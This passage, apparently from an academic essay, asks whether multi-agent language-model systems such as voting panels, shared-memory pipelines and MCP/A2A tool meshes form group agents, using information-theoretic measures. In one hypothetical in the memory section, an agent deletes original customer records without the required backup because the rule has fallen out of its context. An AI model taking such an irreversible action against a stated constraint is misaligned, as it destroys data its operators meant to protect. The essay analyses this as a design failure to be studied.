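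These voters are simulated citizens who follow a formula, so the results don't show how a panel of language models would respond. But median voting has a counterpart in the software panel. Suppose each member estimates the probability that a release will go well and votes yes if its estimate is above 90%. At least two members vote yes exactly when the middle estimate is above 90%, so the panel acts like a single reviewer who holds that estimate. If the company raises the threshold to 95% in every prompt, the panel still acts like that reviewer, now using the 95% threshold. Premise voting resembles a reviewer who holds the middle estimate on each premise separately, which may produce a combination of opinions that no member has.

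This argument assumes that all three models apply the stated bar. A researcher could check this by describing a failed release as cheap in some runs and expensive in others. If the panel becomes stricter by as much as the single reviewer would, it passes the causal test over that range of costs. The panel could pass even if none of the models has information about the others.

### Three separate members or one opinion three times

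The blanket around each member consists of its prompt, any test results it reads, and its votes. No member's output is part of another's input, so once an analyst knows all the inputs, one member's vote gives no further information about another's. The panel and every pair have blankets too, so this criterion again doesn't single out any level. Changing a sentence in A's context window can affect A's vote and the final count, but not B or C. The members are therefore three units under Doubrovinski's intervention conditions. These conclusions follow from the design and assume there is no side channel.

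Models running as separate processes can still agree because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each of three members is wrong about p in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, of cases. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases and the members' information is entirely redundant. Real panels presumably lie in between, and estimating where would require many logged votes on changes whose quality later became known.

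Independent votes can make a panel look like a unit even though its members never interact. If three members each vote by a fair coin toss, one vote gives 0.19 bits of information about the majority's verdict, and all three together give 1 bit. The separate votes add up to only 0.57 bits, so the other 0.43 bits are available only from the votes in combination. A synergy measure would register this information, which the counting rule produces. A researcher who wants to know whether the members form a unit should leave the final count out of the measurement and test whether one member's state affects another's.

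### When the members debate

In a debate, the members read one another's arguments and vote again. List and Pettit mention that discussion might align the members' views and so avoid the dilemma, though they cite doubts that it works. Debate matters for the information measures because it connects the members. An example is the step from the first vote on p to the second, where the first votes are again independent fair coin tosses and the state contains only the votes on p.

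| Panel | One member: A* | One member: nC | Whole panel: A* | Whole panel: nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent members who keep their votes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Identical copies that keep their vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Members who all adopt the first majority | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, joining the members does not lower nC. In the last row, a member's own first vote barely predicts its second, while the three first votes together determine all three second votes. Expanding the system from one member to the whole panel therefore raises A* and lowers nC, which makes the panel the better unit. These calculations assume idealised members. A language model that reads two objections may adopt them, ignore them or change its vote for some other reason. One could test a real panel by replacing one member's argument with a different one and checking whether the others' second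 votes change.

Agreement after a debate is weak evidence that the panel has reasoned well. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) studies groups of language models on questions that have no objectively correct answer and depend on reconciling different values. It uses the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure of group reasoning that political scientists developed and validated on citizen assemblies. Flechtner argues that neither success at mathematics or coding nor respectful, well-justified and engaged discussion is enough to show how well models handle such questions. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning on these questions, but that the evidence does not justify treating them as autonomous deliberative agents.

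The warning applies to only part of the software panel's work. An engineer can check whether the tests cover a change, but whether customers should bear a known risk is partly a question of values. Flechtner is also concerned with the quality of deliberation, and a group can deliberate badly and still be an agent. Consistency is the closer test of List and Pettit's conditions, and a company could measure it from its own logs. It would ask every member to vote separately on p, q and release, before and after debate, and count two kinds of failure. In the first, a member accepts p and q but votes against release, breaking the rule that the impossibility result assumes every member follows. In the second, every member follows the rule but the majorities still conflict, so the inconsistency is in the panel's combined votes.

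## Agents that share persistent memory

The members of a voting panel don't interact before their votes are counted. In many other pipelines, the processes share persistent memory, which makes it harder to say where one agent ends and another begins.

### One conversation, one state, or notes from earlier runs

In the simplest arrangement, several processes read one conversation. *MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes a system that helps physicists use MadGraph, a program that simulates particle collisions. Its Orchestrator, Planner and Reviewer share a conversation history. On its turn, each reads the history, reasons privately and appends a response that all three can then read. The private reasoning stays out of the history because, when it was included, the Orchestrator kept calling the same agent with almost identical instructions. The Orchestrator therefore loses its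 reasoning after each turn, so it adds a short note about its planned next steps to its response, where the other two can also read it.

The Reviewer also uses tools, but in a temporary copy of the conversation. Its tool calls and reasoning stay in the copy, and only its final answer goes back into the original. The agents that run simulations or draw plots have separate conversations and see only the Orchestrator's instructions and their own work. If the shared conversation exceeds 150,000 tokens, another model process summarises the oldest part, and the three agents share the summary.

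A second arrangement keeps one authoritative description of the world. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, present StateGen, a system from the payment company PayPal that generates simulated conversations for training models to use tools. Each scenario starts with a state S that contains facts such as account balances. When the orchestrator makes a tool call a, one model reads the state and writes a response r that has to agree with it. Another model, the state manager, then writes the new state:

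r = Tool(S, a)

S′ = Manager(S, a, r)

The orchestrator calls subagents in the same way as tools, so a finance subagent and a disputes subagent both read and write the same balances. Khedar and colleagues warn that without a shared state, the two could contradict each other after five to ten turns. The state may contain only facts that were there at the start or that were created by a call with write permission. Across 49,331 conversations, a judging model gave a score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, but this figure does not show how much the shared state contributed. The subagents are simulated, and the rule about new facts is an instruction to a model, which might not always follow it.

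Processes can also leave notes for later runs. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) describes agents that assess the strength of an engineering part from a photograph. During a run, each agent reads the results of all earlier agents and adds its own. Afterwards, an engineer measures the real part and marks the errors. The software adds each correction to the responsible agent's memory as a rule to prefer the measured value to the estimated one for similar inputs. Nothing is removed from these memories, and the model's weights do not change. Wilke demonstrated a single cycle with a steel bracket, which does not show that later runs improve.

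MadAgents provides some evidence that such notes can help. A later version has internal documentation that a separate process corrects after mistakes and inefficient runs. One agent took 13 minutes and 34 seconds to answer a question about a procedure, mostly because it had to reconstruct the procedure from source code and the web. With a short description added to the documentation, it took 7 minutes and 37 seconds. Run times vary, so two runs are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

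### Where the store belongs

Suppose a firm is moving its customer records to a new database. Process A copies the records, process B checks the copies, and both read and write one file of notes. An analyst could treat the file as part of each process's boundary, through which the two exchange messages. The file could also be part of a larger agent made up of A, B and the file, much as a person's memory is part of the person. Or it could be part of the environment, as something either process may consult.

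Each of these placements has a Markov blanket. If A and B affect each other only through the file, the text that A reads and writes separates A from B. Another blanket surrounds A, B and the file together, which makes those exchanges internal. If the file belongs to the environment, A's blanket still contains whatever A reads and writes, and the rest of the file lies outside. Whether the file is boundary or environment therefore depends only on how much of it A uses.

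The format of the file matters too. Suppose it contains only a running count of the problems both processes have found. If the count is 1 and the analyst learns that A found the problem, then B found none. Knowing the count makes their findings statistically dependent even if neither process influenced the other, just as knowing that an alarm rang makes burglaries and power surges dependent. If the file lists every entry with its author, this dependence disappears once the analyst knows the entries. A file that only grows, like Wilke's, therefore gives cleaner boundaries than a state that a manager rewrites, unless the analyst also has a log of who wrote what.

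Which experiments count in the causal test of collective agency depends on whether the shared memory file is part of the agent or its environment. Suppose B finds ten faulty copies, but a researcher changes the file to say that B found none. If the file is part of the environment, the researcher has changed the supposed agent's surroundings. A single agent made up of A and B would still know about the ten faults and disregard the file. If A believes the file and deletes the original records, the pair fails the test.

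If the file is inside the agent, the researcher's deletion tampers with the agent's memory. The single-agent model need not cover such tampering, just as the model of the actor and critic did not cover swapped scores, so the pair could pass the test despite the deletion. An analyst should therefore decide whether the file is inside the agent before running the experiment. Otherwise, the analyst could easily choose the placement that gives the preferred result.

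### A plan that outlives its author

Processes can share a store without running at the same time. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic sees the core difficulty of long-running agents as each session beginning with no memory of the previous one. Anthropic's solution uses one agent to set up the project and another to make some progress in each session and leave files for the next one.

Suppose A writes a plan on Monday for moving the records and then ends. B starts on Tuesday with an empty context window, reads the plan and continues the work. A chose the plan from many equally likely ones, so specifying it takes 20 bits. B also reads 10 bits of unpredictable information about the databases and adds a one-bit note to the file to record whether its work succeeded, where success and failure are equally likely. The table shows how well each unit predicts itself (A*) and how much its environment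 adds (nC). Tuesday's step ends just before B does.

| Step | Unit | A* (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: A writes the plan and ends | A | 0 | 0 |
| | File | 0 | 20 |
| | A and file | 20 | 0 |
| Overnight: nothing runs | File | 20 | 0 |
| Tuesday: B reads the plan and works | B | 0 | 30 |
| | File | 20 | 1 |
| | B and file | 20 | 10 |

Overnight, no process exists, but all the information persists. On Monday, A and the file together make a better unit than either alone. On Tuesday, Krakauer and colleagues' method of enlarging a system draws different boundaries depending on where the analyst starts. Starting from B, adding the file raises A* from 0 to 20 and lowers nC from 30 to 10, so the method would include the file. Starting from the file, adding B leaves A* at 20 and raises nC from 1 to 10, so the method would exclude B.

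The plan continues from Monday to Tuesday, moving from A's context window to the file and then to B's context window. A researcher could track it with Doubrovinski's intervention conditions by changing a step before A writes the plan down. If most possible changes can be recovered from B's context window on Tuesday, A and B are stages of one continuing pattern, even though they never ran at the same time.

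A persistent pattern is not enough to show a persistent goal, since a backup disk would preserve the same change. To test for a goal, the firm could cancel the new database overnight and announce this in a message that B reads. If B keeps copying records anyway, the plan has persisted without its goal. B is unlikely to stop if A wrote down only the steps and not the reasons for them.

### What is stored and what is present

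Even if A wrote down its reasons, B might not have them in its context window when B acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish two ways an agent can have a set of goals and constraints over a window of successive steps. The goals and constraints "occur" if each is active at some step in the window, and they are "co-instantiated" if all are active at the same step. In modal logic, where ◇p means that p holds at some step in the window, occurrence is ◇p ∧ ◇q and co-instantiation is ◇(p ∧ q). Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse.

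The difference matters when a process retrieves its memory piece by piece. Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends this over loading everything at the start, because it keeps the context window focused on the current work. Suppose the notes on the database contain one entry that says to delete the old records and another that forbids any deletion before a backup. B retrieves the backup rule while writing a status report, but by the time it retrieves the deletion step, the software has cut the rule from its context window. Both entries were in the window during the session, but never at the same time. B may therefore delete the records without a backup, even though it can retrieve the rule and answer correctly if someone asks about backups.

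Perrier and Bennett measure this with two scores. Weak persistence is the share of windows of steps in which every goal and constraint is active at least once, and strong persistence is the share in which all of them are active at the same step. If a goal is active only at odd steps and a constraint only at even steps, every window of two or more steps includes both, so weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is 0%. Strong persistence is also zero if the context window is too small to hold all the goals and constraints at once. Retrieving more text can lower it, because a long passage may push part of a short list of rules out of the context window.

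These results are proofs about constructed cases, and Perrier and Bennett leave measurements on real systems to future work. Their strong score counts co-instantiation at any step in the window, including one at which the agent does nothing important. For the database, an analyst should therefore check whether the backup rule was in context for the specific model call that issues the deletion command.

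Having information in its context does not guarantee that a model will use it. Perrier and Bennett point to evidence that models use long contexts unevenly, depending on where the information is. Similarly, the MadAgents documentation defined two technical labels, but in an unrelated section, and the agents confused them. According to Plehn and colleagues, reformatting the existing text as a visible list resolved the error.

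Perrier and Bennett write about a single agent, but the same gap can occur between processes. If A's context window contains the backup rule and B's contains the deletion step, the pipeline contains both, but no process can apply the rule to the deletion step. It would then be misleading to say that the pipeline as a whole "has" the rule.

### A store that processes rarely open

A shared store connects processes only to the extent that they read it. Suppose B opens the file in one session out of twenty. When it does, it follows a note that is equally likely to be yes or no. Otherwise, it decides by a fair coin toss. If the logs record when B opened the file, the note provides an average of 0.05 bits of information about B's decision. Without that record, the only evidence of a connection is that B's decision matches the note in 52.5% of sessions. That amounts to about 0.002 bits, so detecting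 the connection would take thousands of sessions.

A* would not reveal this weakness, because any stable content raises A*, even a file that B never opens. A researcher should therefore change the store's content and check whether the surrounding processes behave differently.

Averaging over all sessions can also make a connection look weaker than it is. If B opens the file only before it deletes something, the backup rule might enter B's context in one session out of a hundred and still determine B's most consequential action. The researcher should therefore change the rule and examine the sessions in which B is about to delete records.

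### Designs with declared fields

With a shared file, it is hard to know in advance who will read what. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proposes a design called Agentic Redux that settles this before the system runs. For each role, the designer lists the fields of the state that its tasks require. An agent receives only those fields and cannot change them directly. It must submit each proposed change to a "meta-agent", which sees the whole state and checks the proposal against rules that must always hold. If the proposal passes, the meta-agent changes the state and sends each agent its updated fields. It also records every decision, including refusals and the reasons for them, in a ledger that never loses an entry. Despite its name, the meta-agent decides by a fixed checklist rather than a language model's judgment.

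Sterling illustrates the benefit with a $100,000 budget, from which agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. If each sees only its own data and acts independently, together they may overspend by $5,000. The meta-agent can prevent this by approving one proposal and refusing the other. Letting both agents read a shared balance would not be enough, because both could read it before either had spent anything. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, as long as the software works as specified, but the system would enforce a badly written rule just as strictly.

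In such a design, an analyst can work out each agent's boundary from the declarations, but can easily miss information that an agent infers from the meta-agent's decisions. If A learns that the meta-agent has refused A's request for $45,000, it can infer that B has already spent its $60,000, even though B's spending is not among A's fields. If B was equally likely to have spent the money or not, A has learned 1 bit. The permitted flows therefore depend on the rules as well as the fields, both of which are known in advance.

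Agentic Redux as a whole stays within a limit that neither A nor B could guarantee alone. This is weak evidence of a group agent, because the designer chose the limit and the checklist would enforce it even if the limit no longer served a purpose.

### Commitments and records

Under List and Pettit's theory, a shared memory store needs more than reliable content, because a sentence in a file may only record that someone once decided something. The sentence expresses a commitment of the group if later processes act on it, or revise it for a reason, even when they would have decided differently on their own.

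The state in StateGen resembles a set of shared beliefs, since every simulated subagent has to respect it, but it contains facts and no goals. The plan in MadAgents, which lists steps and their dependencies, comes closer to a shared goal. The software marks a step as blocked until the steps it depends on are completed or skipped, so the plan affects what happens next. But the Orchestrator decides whether to follow or revise the plan, so it is probably the Orchestrator's commitment and not the group's. Wilke's lessons are meant to bind later agents, but they come from an engineer outside the pipeline, so they are more like training.

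*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes a better candidate. Sixteen agents worked in parallel on a shared codebase. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. According to course slides from UT Austin, each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a file with its name to a folder of current tasks. No single agent writes all the files, and if the other agents leave claimed tasks alone, the files guide the agents' work as well as record it. But the files determine only who does what, and the goal of writing a compiler came from Carlini.

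A researcher could test for commitments by adding an entry that contradicts an earlier one. For example, the database notes might say that customer numbers must stay the same, and the new entry might ask for new numbers. If each process follows whichever entry it read last, the store is a source of instructions but does not contain a settled view. If the processes notice the conflict, resolve it and keep to the result in later sessions, the pipeline meets Pettit's demand for consistency over time much better.

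### Wiping, forking and copying the store

Three interventions can help to decide where the store belongs. In the wipe test, the researcher deletes its contents between sessions. If the file was one source of information in the environment, the next process should still pursue the goal and look elsewhere, such as in the databases, for what it needs. If the goal was only in the file, the next process will not take up the job. Since any process is likely to do worse with less information, the researcher should also run a version in which the file is gone but its text appears in the prompt. If this restores the original behaviour, the behaviour depended on the text, and the file was only one way of delivering it.

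One way to test for self-repair is to wipe the file while A and B are still running, because their context windows may still contain parts of it. If they restore the plan without being asked, the pipeline has a mechanism that preserves it. Krakauer and colleagues require such a mechanism of an individual, and a file alone lacks one. Perrier and Bennett define a recovery score that could measure this, although they intended it for corrections from outside. The score is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the difference that remains after the repair to the difference just after the damage. If the wipe removes eight entries and the processes restore six, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

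In the fork test, the researcher copies the store and starts a new pair of processes on each copy, with no contact between the pairs. If both pairs continue the job and respond sensibly to new obstacles, the store was enough to preserve the goal, and one project has become two, as happens when a developer copies a context window. If neither pair can continue, the goal also depended on something else, such as an operator's instructions or the old context windows. The fork alone does not show that the store was part of an agent, since two strangers could also carry out the same written plan.

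In the private-copy test, A and B keep running, but each gets its own copy of the file and can no longer read what the other writes. If they worked well together only because both had read the same plan, little should change, at least at first. If they relied on each other's entries, B will no longer receive updates on which records A has copied, so it may check some too early or miss them. In the compiler project, the agents already had their own copies of the code, so the test would only need to block their exchanges through the shared copy. Without access to each other's claims, they would probably start to duplicate work.

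Such failures show that the store carried messages, but not whether it connected two agents or was part of one. To find out, the researcher has to observe how A and B respond once they can detect the loss. Two agents that each care only about their own task would keep working on their tasks. A single agent that wants a complete and correct transfer would look for another way to share progress, such as having A mark each finished record in the new database, where B can see it.

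Plehn and colleagues later made a similar change to MadAgents for practical reasons. Developers typically train language models on conversations with a single agent, so the team replaced the shared conversation with a separate one for each agent and copied the exchange between the user and the Orchestrator into each. But they also split the Reviewer into three agents and allowed several agents to run in parallel, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of ending the shared conversation.

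## A mesh of models and tools with no central controller

Processes that share a store usually have a single owner, who can inspect, copy or wipe the store. When a pipeline connects models and tools from several companies, nobody can do this for the whole system.

In ordinary software, a service is a program that does one job for other programs. An online shop may have separate services for stock, prices and deliveries. A service mesh is the layer that carries messages between them. A small program called a proxy runs next to each service. It intercepts and encrypts the service's messages, retries failed requests and keeps records. The proxies take their settings from a common control plane, so engineers can change how messages travel without rewriting any service.

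For models and tools, "mesh" means only that they use common protocols and have no single controller. Even an ordinary control plane is not an orchestrator, because it manages traffic rather than the task. If the services belong to different companies, they may not share a control plane.

Programmers normally decide in advance which service calls which, so an analyst can read the connections from the code. But a language model chooses the next service while it runs, based on its latest input. It may also return a different answer when a proxy repeats a request, and the text it returns as data can influence the next model as an instruction would.

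### How the two protocols work

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to tools. MCP's *Tools* (2026) sets out the current rules in a version dated 28 July 2026. A server offers the tools, and a client, which is part of the software around the model, requests a list of them. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the type of input, such as a city's name as text. The model chooses a tool, the client sends the request, and the server returns a result. If the model requests a flight on a past date, the server can return a written description of the error, and the model can correct the date and try again.

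The Model Context Protocol project (2026) removed sessions from its protocol in July, so each request is now self-contained and any copy of the server can answer it. A tool that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a short identifier called a handle. The server stores the basket, and the model must include the handle in later requests. A tool can also stop partway through a call to ask for missing information. The client then repeats the request with the answers and any record of the unfinished call that the server gave it. The tool's server can therefore store the caller's basket while the caller temporarily holds the tool's unfinished work.

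Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand a whole task to another. According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, the caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The caller can read an Agent Card, a public file that describes the agent's skills and how to reach it. The caller then sends a message, and the agent either replies directly or opens a task. The task passes through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". Under A2A's specification, an identifier can link several tasks into one conversation, and the agent may use it to keep a history of earlier exchanges.

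According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the A2A protocol. Huawei has adopted it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps, and Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, with a separate protocol to authorise payments. The number of backers does not show how much work agents with different owners exchange.

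### One travel booking

Suppose a traveller asks her assistant to book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for at most €300. The booking involves four components, each with a different owner: the assistant, an airline's agent, a payment service and a flight search tool that many other programs also use.

| Step | Between | Protocol | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant and search tool | MCP | Route and date; a list of flights and fares |
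| 2 | Assistant and airline's agent | A2A | A request for a seat at €300 or less |
| 3 | Airline's agent and search tool | MCP | The same route and date; competitors' fares |
| 4 | Airline's agent and assistant | A2A | "Input required"; a question about luggage and the answer |
| 5 | Assistant and payment service | MCP | Amount and payee; an authorisation code |
| 6 | Assistant and airline's agent | A2A | The code; "completed" and a ticket |

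No component has a record of all six steps. The assistant has no information about step 3, and the payment service receives only the amount and the payee. The search tool receives two similar requests, with nothing to indicate that they are related. The assistant started the process, but it lacks the control an orchestrator would have over a subagent, so it cannot choose the airline agent's tools or stop that agent from consulting competitors' fares.

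### Telling a tool from an agent

A2A's comparison of the two protocols recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. It describes tools as predictable functions with structured inputs and outputs, which often keep no state and answer in a single exchange. Agents reason, plan, keep state and hold longer dialogues.

The interface often does not reveal this difference. MCP tools can now request input midway and keep state behind handles, while A2A agents can answer a simple request with one message. According to the comparison, an agent could offer some of its skills in a tool-like form. The orchestrator in Khedar and colleagues' StateGen already calls subagents and tools in the same way. Microsoft (2026) offers software that lets developers replace a local agent with a remote one without changing the code that calls it. The protocol's name does not reliably show the difference either, since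 one of the A2A agents in Ghumare's guide has a single skill called "Echo Bot".

Suppose the payment company replaces its fixed program with a language model that assesses the risk of each purchase. The request still contains an amount and a payee, and the answer is still a code or a refusal, so the assistant may never detect the change.

Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test could help distinguish the two, but only the payment company can run it properly. The company could tell the service that the company now bears a larger share of fraud losses, then check whether the service refuses more purchases. The assistant can vary its own requests, but it cannot change who pays for fraud. Even counting the agents in the mesh therefore requires information that different owners hold separately.

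### When a tool is part of the agent that uses it

If a caller relies on a tool for every job, drawing the boundary between them may seem arbitrary. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up, and the notebook is part of his mind.

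Clark and Chalmers's argument relies on four features of Otto's case. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds information in it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the address down because he accepted it as true at the time, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last feature is necessary.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that such cases show only coupling. A commuter may depend on the same train every day without the train becoming part of the commuter. Defenders of the extended mind can reply that their argument is about what the notebook does for Otto, not how often he uses it. This seems right, but it means constant use alone cannot settle whether a tool is part of an agent.

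The shared search tool does poorly on Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The assistant consults it for every flight and gets answers easily, but the search company can withdraw access or change the ranking at any time. The assistant has reason not to trust the tool automatically. Under MCP's rules, clients should check structured results against the declared format, and must distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless they trust the server. Finally, the assistant had no part in putting the fares into the database.

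The airline's agent uses the same tool, so if regular use were enough, the tool would be part of both the buyer's agent and the airline's. Such an overlap is possible. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and a waiter has many customers. But the waiter would remember something about each customer, whereas the flight database is the same for everyone.

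A trip that the assistant saves with the search tool under a handle is a better candidate for being part of the assistant. The assistant chose the content and can rely on it later, much as Otto relies on his notebook. The trip is stored on another company's server, which may delete it after a day without use, so the assistant's access is less secure than Otto's. But the trip could still qualify even if the rest of the tool does not.

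The information measures give a similar result in an example with invented numbers. The assistant begins a step with an empty context window and reads 10 bits, either from the saved trip or from the flight database. The saved trip contains only those 10 bits, and nobody edits it. The database contains 1,000 bits. During the step, airlines unpredictably rewrite 100 of them, but not the 10 that the assistant reads.

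| Unit | A* (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, in either case | 0 | 10 |
| Assistant and saved trip | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant and flight database | 900 | 100 |

Adding the saved trip improves both measures. Adding the database raises A*, but it also raises nC because the airlines' updates enter the unit from outside. However, the measures leave out part of the philosophical argument. An old timetable that nobody edits would score as well as the saved trip, even if the assistant had never accepted anything in it.

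### Boundaries that miss a common cause

Like a subagent, each component in the mesh has a Markov blanket. The assistant's blanket consists of the traveller's messages, the assistant's requests and everything it gets back. A2A's design seems to make these boundaries easy to find, because agents cooperate without access to one another's memory or plans. These conclusions come from the design, and a real mesh may have connections that the protocols do not describe.

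The messages between the assistant and the airline's agent are not enough to separate the two, because both use the search tool. Suppose the tool lists an outdated fare of €240. Both then start from €240 before either has mentioned a price, and an analyst who sees only their messages cannot explain why they agree. The analyst could explain it by adding both sets of search results to the boundary, but the assistant's owner has one set and the airline has the other.

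The search tool can also let callers affect each other without exchanging messages. If it marks a route as popular after many searches, one traveller's request changes what another traveller's assistant reads. MCP does not allow a server's list of tools to change as a side effect of earlier requests on a connection, but this rule does not cover the tools' results.

A shared base model is harder to detect. If its weights stay fixed and the analyst knows everything that both agents read, sharing the model does not by itself make their outputs dependent, because the software samples each output separately. But an unrecorded update can make the agents look connected, as it can with two subagents. Suppose the old version reads "05/06" as 5 June and the new one reads it as 6 May, and the assistant and the airline's agent both use the same version to read the traveller's original note. If the two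 versions are equally likely, seeing how one agent reads the date gives 1 bit of information about how the other reads it, although neither has influenced the other.

In a mesh, the analyst may be unable to add the model version to the boundary, since an A2A caller does not learn which model is behind an agent. Reid and colleagues studied correlated weaknesses among agents built on similar models, but assumed that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured. Such an organisation can at least list its base models. Reid and colleagues expected coordination problems to multiply among separately owned agents, which they left to future work.

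A researcher can distinguish a common cause from direct influence by changing the input to only one agent. For example, they could replace the assistant's search result with a false fare of €200 and leave the airline agent's unchanged. If the two agents agreed only because of the search tool, the airline's agent will keep using €240, at least until the assistant mentions the other figure.

The grouping also changes with every request. The next traveller may choose another airline and payment company but use the same search tool. Even within one booking, different copies of the search server may answer steps 1 and 3. A boundary around particular processes would soon be out of date. Methods that let a component's role change might follow a booking better, but they would need records from all four owners.

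### A unit that lasts for seconds

When several components complete a booking together, the information measures can identify them as a unit, but only briefly. Suppose that just before the final exchange, the assistant holds the traveller's choice of seat (3 bits), the airline's agent holds a booking code (5 bits) and the payment service holds an authorisation code (4 bits), all independent. A few seconds later, each component has a full record of all 12 bits. A minute after that, all three are working for different customers, each of whom supplies 12 unpredictable bits, and their working states contain nothing from the old booking.

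| Unit | Final exchange: A* | Final exchange: nC | Later: A* | Later: nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Airline's agent | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Payment service | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

During the final exchange, adding components raises A* and lowers nC until the unit includes all three and is informationally closed. A minute later, the same three components carry no information about their joint future. An analyst who averaged over a whole day would hardly notice the few seconds when they formed a unit, so the measurement has to follow individual bookings.

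Some connections last longer. The airline's agent may keep the conversation's history so the traveller's assistant can return next week to change the seat. Each company's retention policy then partly determines how long the unit lasts. Even so, closure is weak evidence of an agent. Two banks' computers can exchange the details of a transfer without any outside input, but we would not say they become one agent during the transfer.

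### Several owners without a common view

The components also act for different principals, the people or organisations whose interests they serve. The traveller wants a low fare, the airline wants a high one, the payment company wants to avoid fraud, and the search company may earn a commission. All four gain from a successful booking, but buyers and sellers in any market have a similar common interest and do not usually form a further agent.

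List and Pettit's theory requires the group to have beliefs and goals of its own, and the mesh has no procedure for forming them. Suppose the search tool gives the departure time as 9:00 and the airline's agent gives 9:30. The assistant may accept the airline's time, while the payment service doesn't need the departure time. Nothing makes either time the group's belief. MCP and A2A standardise how participants exchange requests and results, but provide no way to combine their judgments. The mesh is therefore probably not a group agent, though several of its components may be agents.

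Jørgensen and colleagues' test could support or undermine this verdict. The researcher could disable the search tool after the airline's agent has read the competitors' fares but before the assistant has seen any. A single agent trying to find the traveller the best flight would pass those fares to the assistant. An agent that works only for the airline would probably withhold them and offer its own flight. If the fares reached the assistant in many such trials, that would be some evidence of a common goal, although the airline might have instructed its agent to be open with customers.

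Adding a fixed rule and a shared ledger could turn part of the mesh into a group agent. For example, the airline, the payment company and the search company might agree on a procedure for suspected fraud. Their components each judge whether the traveller's identity is genuine and whether the card is stolen. The rule combines these judgments into one verdict that all three companies must act on. The ledger records each verdict, and later verdicts must be consistent with earlier ones unless the members revise the earlier ones by an agreed procedure. As a group, the three could then hold a view that differs from every member's and keep it consistent over time, as Pettit requires.

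A ledger without the rule would only record separate decisions, as a list of payments does. With the rule but no ledger, the companies could contradict last week's verdict without noticing. The group would also differ from the set of components that serves a booking. The group would exclude the traveller's assistant, which the rule does not bind, and would persist between bookings.

A2A allows an agent to reject a task, so a researcher could test whether the verdicts guide the members by choosing bookings that the airline's agent would accept on its own. If the agent rejects these bookings when the joint verdict is fraud, and accepts them when the researcher reverses the verdict, then the group's verdict controls the agent's action even when that loses the airline a sale.

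## Ten models that guess a number without communicating

The verdicts on orchestrators, panels, shared stores and meshes are based mostly on how those systems are designed. For one kind of group, the information criterion has been measured on language models. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, recorded groups of models playing a guessing game and tested whether each group carried information that its members did not carry separately.

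Cognitive scientists devised the game for people. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50. A program adds up the ten numbers and compares the total with a hidden target. If the total is wrong, the program sends every agent the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", and all ten guess again. The agents do not see one another's guesses, and nobody tells them how many players there are.

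### Why identical players oscillate

A single player guessing the target directly could use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding the half that the feedback rules out. This fails in a group if everyone does it the same way. Riedl (2026), in a summary of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total of 50 is too low, and if all guess 6, the total of 60 is too high. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group jumps back and forth across 55 without hitting it. The group could succeed if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which number.

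The feedback can also mislead an individual agent. An agent that has read "too low" after guessing 5 and "too high" after guessing 6 may conclude that no whole number is left. Some agents running on the model Qwen3 then reasoned in circles and never produced a guess. Riedl got more of them to finish by adding a prompt line telling the model to repeat its last guess if it had re-evaluated the guess more than once.

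Before the main experiments, Riedl ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1 to see how hard the task was. The games covered 13 group sizes, from 3 to 15 agents, and 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 50 games for each combination. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. Randomness may have helped by making identical models less likely to make identical guesses. Riedl then chose groups of ten agents and a temperature of 1.

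### The three conditions

The main experiments used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in three conditions. In the plain condition, each agent's prompt contained the goal, its own past guesses with the feedback on each, and advice to use binary search. In the persona condition, the prompt also described a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computers and likes classical music. Each group received ten personas from a set of twenty. In the third condition, agents had personas and were also told to think step by step about what the others might guess, consider whether others were guessing higher or lower, and adapt to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for the ability to understand what others think.

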